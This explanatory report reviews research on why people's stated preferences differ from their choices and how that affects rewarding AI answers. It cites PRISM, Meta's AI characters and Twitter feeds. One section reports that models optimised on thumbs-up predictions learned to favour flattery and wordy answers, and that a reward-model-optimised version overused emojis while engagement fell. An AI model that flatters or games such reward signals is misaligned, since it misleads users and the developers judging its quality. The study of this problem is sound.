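A developer can align a model to what people say they want or to what they choose, and for someone like Dennis the two differ. Economists and psychologists studied such mismatches long before chat assistants existed and found several causes. Sometimes what people say is a poor guide to what they want, sometimes what they choose is, and sometimes the two don't conflict because the question and the choice were about different things.

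### Questions that don't match the choice

Suppose Ruth, who has trouble walking, says she cares about the environment but takes a taxi to the shops. Her general attitude is only one of many influences on that trip, and nobody asked her about taxis, so this only looks like a gap between her stated and revealed preferences.

An attitude predicts an act best when the question about it names the same action, object, situation and time as the act. Attitude researchers call this the principle of compatibility. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) gives a typical example of such a question, which asks people to rate "recycling plastics each week over the next month" from bad to good. Their answer to whether they care about the planet would predict their recycling less well.

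Some arithmetic shows how a general attitude can be genuine and still predict a single act poorly. Suppose an attitude has a correlation of 0.3 with each of 20 different acts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Suppose also that the other influences on each act, such as time and money, are independent of those on the rest. The attitude's correlation with the average of all 20 acts is then

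0.3 / √(0.3² + (1 − 0.3²) / 20) ≈ 0.81

Over 20 acts, the other influences largely cancel out, so a researcher will find a much larger gap when comparing a broad statement with one choice than with many.

Measuring what people say and what they choose by different methods can also create a gap. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) cites an experiment on how much money people would accept to give something up, which used an open question for the hypothetical amount and an auction for the real one. Its ratios of hypothetical to real amounts were at least 17 times the average in similar studies, and we can't tell how much of that difference came from the switch to an auction.

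### Hypothetical questions cost nothing

Even when the question matches the choice, someone can say they would pay $20 without having to pay it. Economists call the resulting overstatement hypothetical bias. They measure it by asking people what they would pay, having the same people or a similar group actually pay, and dividing the stated amount by the real one, so a ratio of 1 means no bias.

List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about 3. Murphy and colleagues later selected studies more strictly, including only those that used the same method to measure hypothetical and actual values. Across 83 comparisons from 28 studies, the median ratio of hypothetical to actual value was 1.35, so people typically overstated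 by about a third. A few very large ratios, which the researchers couldn't explain, raised the mean to 2.60. The ten largest averaged 10.3, and the other 73 averaged 1.54.

Other reviews also differ on the average ratio. It was 3.2 in the 159 comparisons reviewed by Kanya and colleagues (2019), and about 2 in *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which used 462 observations from 87 studies. In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt found an overstatement of just 21%, with a larger bias for more valuable products. Murphy and colleagues also found that the ratio rose with the amount people stated. Part of that rise may be automatic, because overstating by more makes the stated amount larger.

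When people say what they want from an AI assistant, the downside they leave out is usually the time it takes. It takes Amira no effort to write in her settings that she wants thorough answers, but she then has to spend time reading them.

### People don't carry out all their intentions

A person can answer sincerely and still not do what they said. Psychologists study this by recording what people intend to do and later checking what they did. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour across 422 studies. Conner and Norman report 0.42 across 465 studies. Squaring these correlations shows that intentions account for 18% to 28% of the variation in behaviour.

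A correlation can't show that changing an intention would change behaviour, because something else, such as past habits, could affect both. *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore collected 47 experiments that had strengthened one group's intentions. On average, that group scored 0.66 standard deviations higher than the comparison group in intentions, but only 0.36 higher in behaviour. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the first group had stronger intentions than 75% of the comparison group, but outdid only 64% of them in behaviour. Some of the change in behaviour may not have come from intentions, since Conner and Norman note that 15 further experiments hardly changed intentions but still shifted behaviour by 0.20 standard deviations.

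Most of the gap comes from people who intend to act and then don't, and Sheeran and Webb describe many reasons why. In one experiment, 8% of healthy young participants forgot to do something they had intended to do five seconds earlier, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided. People also miss the right moment, fall back on a habit or give in to a distraction. Intentions predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, possibly because the same goal is harder to reach with less time and money.

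People who fail to act often did want to. Someone who forgets to take their medicine hasn't revealed a preference for going without it, and what they said beforehand is better evidence of what they want.

### Answers that make people look good

People also give answers that make them look good, to others or to themselves. The size of this effect is hard to measure, because a flattering answer may also be sincere. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment that gives some indication. Participants chose between better air quality and an upgraded computer, and also said how much money each improvement was worth to them. In 41% of cases, they chose the air but put a higher monetary value on the computer.

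The experimenters had predicted this, partly because people can give nobler reasons for choosing clean air. But computers also have familiar prices, which may have raised the amounts people gave, so it's uncertain whether self-presentation explains the full 41%. The result also suggests that self-presentation can affect choices as well as words. Here the choice was the more flattering response, and people may choose more respectably when they know a researcher or company is recording their choices.

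### Self-control fails

People sometimes do things they would rather not do. *Digital Addiction*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), studied this with about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits. These took effect the next day, and users mostly couldn't override them immediately.

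Nobody paid participants to set limits, yet 78% set ones that restricted their app use, and they kept using the limits through the final weeks. Access to the limits cut use of these apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks.

This is stronger evidence than a survey in which people complain about their phone use, because a limit has real consequences. It also shows that revealed preferences can conflict with each other. A person reveals one preference by setting a limit on Monday and another by scrolling until it stops them on Tuesday. As with the investment described by Beshears and colleagues, we can't tell from behaviour alone which preference to follow.

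Allcott and colleagues also paid a random subset of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the three weeks of payments and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. Using an economic model that includes both habit and self-control, they estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use.

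That estimate depends on the model's assumptions. The participants were also volunteers recruited through Facebook and Instagram adverts early in the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits. Even if the figure is right, more than two thirds of the use would remain if people had perfect self-control, so heavy use alone does not show that someone would rather stop.

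### People misjudge their own reasons

What people say can also differ from what they choose because they don't know what affected their choice. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a study in which 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually all of them denied that it had mattered.

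Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may have denied the influence of the stockings' position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also objects that many readers have drawn the wrong lesson. The position was a cause of the decision process, not part of it, so people could miss its influence and still be able to observe how they decide.

People are much better at reporting what drives their choices when they know what they are weighing up. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had 723 people each make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of its kitchen. Participants then said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their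 choices.

The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two experiments with homes, and 0.57 in the one with films. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44. About half of the participants in the experiments with homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without those participants. Outside observers, who saw the same choices and earned more for accurate answers, judged the weights less accurately than the participants did. Participants therefore seem to have had some direct knowledge of how they had decided.

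Morris and colleagues made accurate reporting easier by telling participants to pay attention to how they chose and questioning them straight afterwards. Even so, participants' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. The two studies are compatible if people can usually report how they weighed the things they considered, but not the influence of something they would never have thought relevant. Dennis may know that he values detail without realising that he favours whichever reply is on the right.

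### Preferences that form when someone asks

The explanations so far assume that people already have a preference, even if they misreport it or fail to act on it. But people often construct one only when someone asks, as Chen and colleagues pointed out, and Slovic argues that the form of the question then affects the result. Much of his evidence comes from bets, including these two from an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino:

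| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12, to win 12 chips | 1/12, to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Riskier bet | 2/12, to win 79 chips | 10/12, to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

Participants first chose between a safer bet and a riskier one, and later gave the lowest price they would accept for each. They chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet asked a higher price for the riskier one.

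People with such preferences can lose money without placing a bet. Suppose someone prefers the safer bet but values it at 10 chips and the riskier one at 15. An experimenter could sell them the riskier bet for 15 chips, let them swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for 10. The person would be 5 chips poorer, and the experimenter could repeat the trades. In an earlier study, experimenters took money this way from participants who stuck to their answers.

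Slovic's explanation is that naming a price makes people think about the amounts of money, so the 79 chips stand out, while choosing makes them think more about their chance of winning. When researchers tested this idea by replacing the cash prizes with things such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

Carelessness alone doesn't explain reversals. Economists who set out to discredit the finding offered special incentives and still observed reversals. They disappeared only in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

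This view of preferences applies mainly to choices that are important, complex or unfamiliar. People may still know what they like for breakfast, but the length of a computer's answers is less familiar. Dennis might think about his time when a menu offers "short" or "long", but about what the shorter reply leaves out when he sees two finished ones.

### What better questions can fix

Better survey methods can reduce some of these problems. Asking a more specific question removes the apparent gap between a general attitude and a particular act. To reduce hypothetical bias, researchers can remind people of their budgets, warn them that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay, or adjust the answers afterwards. In nine studies that reported results both with and without such corrections, Murphy and colleagues found that the mean ratio of hypothetical to actual values fell from 5.42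 to 1.59 with correction, and the median fell from 2.66 to 1.18.

People may also answer differently if they expect their answers to have an effect. Little (2012) describes an approach in economics that distinguishes surveys respondents believe could influence a decision from surveys they believe will have no effect. A setting that changes an assistant's next reply is closer to the first kind than a questionnaire about an imaginary assistant.

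But a better question can't make someone remember their intention next week, resist a distraction, or report an influence they never noticed. And if someone has no settled preference, careful questioning will help them form one. Slovic cites a proposal that survey designers should accept this and work as "architects" who help build people's values, not as "archaeologists" who uncover them. Two equally careful surveys might then lead the same person to different preferences.

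### When words predict choices well

Stated preferences are still often a good guide. Half of the ratios collected by Murphy and colleagues were between 0.85 and 1.50. They also cite an earlier review in which the values people stated in surveys correlated at 0.89 with the values economists inferred from market behaviour.

The amounts people say they would pay can correlate highly with what they really would pay and still be different. If everyone said exactly three times the real amount, the correlation would be perfect. But that kind of exaggeration often doesn't matter when the only question is which of two things a person prefers, because it leaves the order unchanged.

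Stability over time is one of the best signs that someone will act on an intention. In a study described by Conner and Norman, the correlation between intentions and behaviour was 0.60 for people with more stable intentions and 0.27 for those with less stable ones. By this standard, it is encouraging that 92% of returning PRISM participants still agreed with instructions they had written two years earlier.

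Experience with a behaviour makes people's intentions more stable, so at first their intentions predict the behaviour better. Sheeran and Webb add that, with enough repetition, the behaviour becomes habitual and intentions matter less. Intentions also predict behaviour better when the act is easy, and when the intention comes from a person's own beliefs instead of social pressure.

What people say also predicts their behaviour better when they are describing what they enjoy than when they are describing what they think is good for them. Conner and Norman report a correlation of 0.30 between behaviour and how pleasant or interesting people find an activity, compared with 0.19 for how healthy or valuable they think it is. Dennis's setting would therefore be good evidence of what he wants if he had tried answers of different lengths, kept the setting for months and liked reading short answers.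 It would be much weaker evidence if he had picked it on his first day because he felt busy people ought to want short answers.

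## Do stated preferences predict which AI answers people reward?

People who say an attribute matters to them tend to reward AI answers that have it, but the effect is small and appears only under some ways of measuring the attribute. The most detailed evidence comes from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, in which Chen and colleagues compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they valued with how they rated 29,347 answers.

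### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Chen and colleagues used seven of PRISM's sliders, on which participants rated how important it was that a model reflect their values, be creative, write fluently, be factual, cover several viewpoints, be safe and be helpful. Many people rated nearly everything as important, so the researchers calculated relative priorities by subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings and dividing by the spread of that person's ratings. On this scale, someone who gave factuality 95 and everything else 85 has a clear priority. The 33 people who gave all seven attributes the same rating have no relative priorities, so the researchers left them out of these tests.

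The researchers compared only answers to the same opening message, so neither a generous rater nor an easy subject could distort the results. Their formula for a rating was

rating = conversation average + Σ (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect

The features are properties of the text, such as length. The model effect accounts for some models being better in general, and the position effect accounts for where the answer appeared on the screen. Each weight is the number of extra rating points, out of 100, associated with a feature being one standard deviation higher.

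To bring in stated priorities, the researchers let each weight vary between people:

weight for a person = average weight + γ × that person's priority

If people reward what they say they value, γ should be positive. A γ of 1 would mean that someone whose priority for an attribute is one standard deviation higher gives one more rating point for each standard deviation increase in that attribute.

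### The survey left out the strongest feature

The researchers measured twelve features. Seven were meant to match the survey's attributes, and five were properties that the survey had not mentioned. These six show the range of the results:

| Feature | Matching survey attribute | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
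| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Phrases urging caution | Safety | +0.05 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings, although no slider asked about it. The answers were short, with a median of 57 words, and the word limit cut off 13% of them mid-sentence. The result therefore doesn't show that people would prefer 800 words to 400.

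The weight on length was also 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and it rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in the length of the participant's own message. So someone can want a long answer to one question and a short answer to another without changing their mind.

People may also have chosen longer answers for qualities they associated with length. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, so a person who asked for facts and then picked the longest answer may have done so because it seemed to contain the most facts.

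### Three ways to measure the same attribute

Chen and colleagues first tested the priorities against the seven matching text features. They found no clear link between what people said they valued and what they rewarded (average γ = 0.09, 95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25).

However, most of these features were poor measures of the attributes. For factuality, the researchers counted numbers and capitalised words, so a false answer full of names and dates would score well. This count had almost no association with how factual participants thought an answer was. Phrases such as "consult a professional" didn't make answers seem safer to them either.

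The second measure combined all twelve features, giving the most weight to those that best predicted how people perceived the attribute. The third used a profile of each of the 21 models instead of the text of the answer. After each conversation, participants had rated their favourite opening answer on all seven attributes, and the researchers averaged these ratings to get the profiles. They built the profiles from half of the participants and tested them on the other half, so that nobody's own perceptions were used to explain their ratings.

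| How the researchers measured the attribute | Average γ |
|---|---|
| One text feature chosen to match it | 0.09 |
| All text features, weighted by perception | 0.42 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model | 0.93 |

With the third measure, people who put factuality first did give relatively higher ratings to models that others saw as factual. The same pattern held on average across the seven attributes.

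Models that people saw as factual also tended to seem helpful and fluent to them, so the profiles might measure only overall quality. To check this, the researchers mismatched the attributes, for example by testing whether people who prioritised one attribute favoured models known for another. Across six mismatches, the average γ was −0.06 and the highest was 0.28. When the researchers instead removed each model's overall quality from its profile, γ fell to 0.29 but remained clearly above zero.

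The profiles might still have done better only because they average many people's judgements and so are less noisy than a single text feature. The effect is also small. The best and worst answers to a message typically differed by 52 points, so an extra 0.93 points would seldom change which answer came first.

### Concrete requests say more about length

People's written feedback predicted how much they rewarded longer answers, but their relative priorities on the seven sliders did not. Participants left this feedback after each conversation. According to a set of search rules, 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at least once, and 24% asked for longer ones.

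For each conversation, the researchers scored the participant's feedback on their other conversations by taking the share that asked for shorter answers and subtracting the share that asked for longer ones. The weight on length fell by 6.16 points for each full unit of this score. Someone who asked for shorter answers in one of five other conversations would score 0.2, so their weight would be about 1.2 points lower than that of someone who never mentioned length.

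The average weight was 5.56, so this person would still tend to rate longer answers higher. Dennis, who asks for short answers and picks long ones, may be a similar case. His setting may correctly reflect that he wants less extra length than other people do, but it could be misleading if treated as an instruction to make every answer short.

Requests in earlier conversations also predicted how much weight people gave to length in later ones, so people weren't only explaining ratings they had already given. Oddly, requests had no clear link with ratings in the same conversation. The search rules were also crude. A human coder's checks suggest that they found only about a fifth of the requests and that about a quarter of their matches were wrong.

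Participants had also said how much each attribute mattered when they chose their favourite answer. These reasons closely matched how they perceived the answer but were only weakly related to its measured features. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people can overlook what influenced them. But participants gave their reasons and perceptions together, after choosing the answer, so they may have made the two agree.

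### Why six conversations aren't enough

People seem to differ consistently in how much they reward length. After adjusting for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people generally prefer shorter answers.

Identifying those people is much harder. When Chen and colleagues randomly split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated the weight the person gave to length from each half, the two estimates had a correlation of only about 0.02. This low correlation is not evidence that people lack a stable preference.

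Suppose we have 1,400 identical-looking coins, half of which land heads 60% of the time and half 40% of the time. If we toss each coin six times, the number of heads per coin has a variance of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for fair coins. With 1,400 coins, that is enough to show that the coins differ. But a coin that lands heads four times out of six still has a 31% chance of being one that favours tails. The correlation between the number of heads in each coin's first three tosses and its last three would be only 0.11, even though no coin's bias changes.

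PRISM participants are harder to measure than these coins because the weight a person gave to length varied about as much from one conversation to the next as it did between people, and each conversation offered only a few answers to compare. Even when the researchers simulated participants with stable differences of the size they had estimated, the correlation between halves was only 0.044. Doubling the differences raised it to 0.133.

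A standard formula for test reliability gives a rough estimate of how much data is needed. If estimates from two sets of three conversations correlate at 0.044, each set would need about 65 conversations for the correlation to reach 0.5. A better estimation method might need fewer, but six would still be far too few.

The evidence for stable differences relies on a statistical model, which found them for five of the twelve features. For length, the signal was far stronger than in any simulation without such differences. A second method that makes fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm the result for length.

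### Predicting the next choice

Chen and colleagues then tested whether information about a person helps predict which of two answers that person will rate higher. A pooled model with no personal information was right for 65.8% of pairs. The table shows how the result changed with each addition:

| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add written feedback from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
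| Add which models the person had liked | +0.13 |
| Add the person's description of an ideal AI | +0.06 |
| Add slider ratings, using other people's perceptions of the models | +0.02 |
| Add the person's own feature weights | −0.02 |
| Add slider ratings, using text features | −0.23 |
| Add demographic details and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

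A gain of 0.13 percentage points means one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs, while the better pooled model gained one in 90. That model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and can learn, for example, that one feature matters only when another is present. Written feedback was the only personal information that gave a statistically clear gain, but the researchers made twelve comparisons and did not correct for multiple testing.

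Some additions made the predictions worse, probably because the model learned chance patterns that didn't hold for new people. The person's own feature weights improved predictions of how high a rating would be, but not of which answer would win. The small gains fit the results of *PRISM-X*, where individual training added little to pooled training. But both studies used the same PRISM ratings, so they aren't independent evidence.

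### More choices from fewer people

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected far more choices from each person. Sixty readers answered a survey about their reading habits and tastes, then chose one extract from each of 100 pairs of short literary extracts. Readers who saw the same pairs agreed only slightly more often than chance.

A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted 75.8% of that reader's other choices, while the best model that used survey answers predicted about 62%. Choices therefore seem much more informative than survey answers.

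The 75.8% is almost certainly too high. The researchers tested each model on about ten pairs after each of ten passes through the training data, and kept the best result. A model that made new random predictions after every pass would average about 74% under this procedure. Real models' predictions change much less between passes, so the distortion is smaller, but its size is unknown. A simpler model, trained on each reader's choices without picking the best pass, was right about 62% of the time, no better than the best model that used the survey.

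A language model given only a reader's survey answers and demographic details reached 61% accuracy. But a model can predict many choices just by knowing what most readers like, so this result doesn't prove the survey was useful. The data therefore don't clearly favor either stated preferences or choices.

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, report a clearer mismatch. Fifty people compared pairs of emails and chose which one they would rather have an AI draft. They later ranked urgency as the most important factor, but their choices were predicted by the effort of writing the email and not by urgency. Weighting the factors by people's own rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on their choices. But urgency and effort were almost tied in the rankings, with averages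 of 2.06 and 2.18, so participants hadn't dismissed effort.

### Plans people prefer and plans that help

All these studies predict people's choices without testing whether those choices were good for them. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. They gave 126 people maths and trivia questions that had right answers, each with two step-by-step plans written by a language model. Participants picked the plan they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, then used one of the two, assigned at random.

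For each question, the researchers compared the plan most people preferred with the one that led to faster and more accurate answers, after adjusting for each person's skill. The two matched for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

One maths question asked how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game. Most people preferred a plan that worked with totals for all 15 games and divided at the end, but only 30% of those who used it were right the first time. The other plan worked with points per game from the start, and 100% of those who used it were right the first time. People also tended to prefer shorter plans, though in maths a plan's length had no clear relation to how much it helped.

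Some of this mismatch may be noise. Only seven people on average used each plan, so when two plans were about equally good, chance could easily decide which one counted as more helpful, and no method of choosing between them could match the result every time.

A second comparison avoids most of that problem. Because the researchers assigned plans at random, they could compare people who received the plan they had picked with people who received the other one. The two groups were mostly about equally accurate and fast. Training a separate model on each person's choices wouldn't have solved this, because people weren't good at picking what helped them personally. But they chose before trying either plan, and might have chosen better afterwards.

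### What a thumbs-up measures

Commercial developers have much more data, including the reactions people click while they chat. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta used such data to develop AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but found four reasons not to optimise the characters directly for these predictions:

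- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question, then gave one to the final answer. The prediction model therefore favoured wordy answers over useful questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common, so the model learned to favour flattery.
- Positive reactions were more common for some activities than for others, so the model could score well by recognising the activity, such as romantic role-play or making images, without judging the answer.
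- The model gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

In each case the thumbs-up may have been sincere, but it reflected the timing, the activity and the rest of the conversation as well as the latest answer. Treating it as a judgement of that answer alone was a mistake.

Meta's twelfth version failed in a related way, but the cause was a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. The reward model rated the new version's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. Yet active users engaged with the new version 2.9% less, and it had started to overuse emojis. Meta has since used the thumbs-up predictions only to help rank candidate answers when it selects training examples.

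Meta measured success throughout by engagement, another revealed preference. Its experiments show which versions of the model people used more, but not whether people would endorse that use on reflection.

### How much of the gap is real?

No study separates how much of the gap between stated and revealed preferences is real and how much is measurement error, but the evidence suggests that measurement accounts for much of the apparent gap in PRISM. The same people's stated priorities appeared unrelated to their ratings when researchers measured the answers by text features, but related when they used other people's perceptions of the answers. The strong effect of length on ratings doesn't contradict the stated priorities either, because none of the sliders covered length.

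People's choices are also a noisier measure than the reasons they give. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half, the reasons correlated at 0.55 to 0.76 between the halves, while the estimated feature weights hardly correlated at all. So if a person's words disagree with weights estimated from six conversations, the weights are more likely to be wrong. The poor text features can explain the average γ of 0.09, but this noise can't, because it largely cancels out over more than a thousand people.

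Some of the gap exists because people have trouble putting their preferences into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. The AI predicted 71% of their later choices from the instructions and 74% from their earlier choices, and two earlier choices were as useful as the instructions. But when another AI wrote the instructions, they worked about as well as the full set of choices, so it was possible to put the preferences into words. Participants also picked the method that worked better for them, instructions or earlier choices, only about as often as they would have by chance.

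Better measurement probably wouldn't close the gap completely. Even the best measure in PRISM showed only a weak link between stated preferences and the answers people rewarded, and the sliders barely improved predictions. But that measure gave every answer from a model the same score, so it couldn't show whether people rewarded a particularly factual answer from a usually less factual model.

The study of plans gives the clearest sign of a real gap, which is between what people choose and what helps them. Participants knew the goal, yet they did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen. Their choice didn't affect which plan they received, though, so some may not have chosen carefully. A developer who collected more of these choices would learn more precisely which plans appeal to people, but not which plans work.

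## Which preferences should a model follow when words and choices disagree?

A user's words and choices may disagree even if a developer measures both carefully. The assistant then needs a rule for which to follow. More data can't supply that rule, because very different preferences can produce the same choices.

### Two explanations for the same choices

Suppose Amira says she wants frank feedback on her writing. But when an assistant offers her a frank reply and a flattering one, she picks the flattering one 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the flattering reply has a lead of ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85. That lead may have two parts:

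P(Amira picks the flattering reply) = σ(liking + impulse)

Liking is how much more a user would value the flattering reply than the frank one on reflection, so it is negative if she would value the frank one more. Impulse is her momentary attraction to praise, which she would rather resist.

| Explanation | Liking | Impulse | Total lead | Predicted choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira likes flattery | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 70% flattering |
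| Amira dislikes flattery but finds it hard to resist | −0.5 | 1.35 | 0.85 | 70% flattering |

Both explanations fit her choices equally well, and collecting more choices of the same kind would only measure the total more precisely. But the assistant should flatter her if the first explanation is true and be frank if the second is.

The developer might be able to tell the two explanations apart by asking Amira today which sort of feedback she wants next week. If the delay removes the impulse, she should still choose flattery 70% of the time under the first explanation, but only 38% under the second. A few dozen choices would usually be enough.

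However, this test assumes that the delay removes the impulse completely. If the delay only halves it, the second explanation gives a lead of −0.5 + 0.675 = 0.175, and Amira picks flattery 54% of the time. A developer relying on this assumption would conclude that she mildly likes flattery, when she actually dislikes it. The delay could also distort her choice if she picks frank feedback for next week because she likes to think of herself as someone who can take it.

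### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this problem. It models a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions.

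The first part of the proof shows that behaviour alone rules out no reward function. Any behaviour fits any reward function if the planner ignores the reward and simply produces that behaviour. "Behaviour" here covers what the person would do in every possible situation, including answering a survey or choosing a week ahead. New kinds of data can therefore narrow down what someone wants only if we also assume something about how the data relate to their wants.

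Scientists often deal with this sort of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing, and their behaviour has no purpose.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds perfectly.
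- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and fails perfectly.

Some unrealistic explanations of a person's behaviour need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation also has to specify which biases the person has and how strong they are, so it is probably longer, although the paper argues this only informally. Simplicity also can't distinguish a realistic explanation from its opposite. If we reverse everything a person wants, and also reverse how they act on their wants, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour and, written as a program, is nearly the same length.

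People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions they didn't learn from observation. In one of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game, which could fit either of two opposite goals. She may want to win and think Bob's cards are probably weak, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are strong. We could try to tell which by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but we would still be assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

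Some normative assumptions are easy to accept. If Dennis tends to pick whichever reply is on the right, a developer can randomise the positions, measure the effect and subtract it. Subtracting it assumes that nobody wants an answer because of where it appears on the screen. A preference for flattery is harder to discount, because some people sincerely want encouragement. A developer might treat later regret as a sign that a choice was a mistake, but people can also regret good choices.

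A method can depend on a disputed assumption that is easy to miss. *MTRec* (2025) describes a recommendation system that tries to estimate users' satisfaction from their behaviour. For example, if someone clicks on a headline and then avoids similar stories, the system can infer that they disliked the article. But the method assumes that users always act to maximise their total satisfaction, so someone who keeps watching videos they regret will look satisfied. In a seven-day trial on a video platform, the method increased average viewing time by 7%, which could mean that users were happier or that they found it harder to stop.

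### When people use something more and benefit less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examine this ambiguity with a mathematical model. They compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The guest obviously enjoys the crisps, so the host might refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping the host would take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

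In the model, each user has an impulsive side, system 1, and a deliberate side, system 2. The user looks at one item after another, such as short videos. While system 2 is still interested, each item is worth v on average. The time it takes could have gone to something else worth W. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q. Once system 2 has had enough, the user gets nothing more from the videos, but after each item there is a probability p that system 1 carries on to the next one anyway. The average results of a visit are

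session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items that system 2 wanted, and the second covers the extra ones. Suppose v = 2 and W = 1. The table shows what happens as the platform changes its content:

| Content | q | p | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
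| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

In the last two rows, the platform records the same average session of nine items, but users benefit nine times as much in one case as in the other. If the platform made its original content even harder to stop watching, with p = 0.85, a visit would do more harm than good, and a user who foresaw this would stay away. As the platform raised p toward that level, it would see sessions grow longer until the user suddenly left.

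Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough.

Based on this model, a platform could try to tell these cases apart by asking people how satisfied they are after short and long sessions, or how long they had wanted to stay. It could also check whether longer sessions come with fewer people choosing to visit. None of these measures would make a good target by itself, since a platform with no visitors would cause no regretted use. The model also rests on the normative assumption that system 2's preferences are the real ones. This is reasonable for crisps, but people can also be too strict with themselves.

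### What users wanted from their Twitter feeds

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how well engagement matches stated preferences on Twitter (now X). In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users. One contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the user, chosen largely by predicted engagement. The other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, without knowing which set it came from.

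Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than those in the other set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's selection was also angrier and more partisan, and left users feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so for political content, how people used the site conflicted with what they said they wanted.

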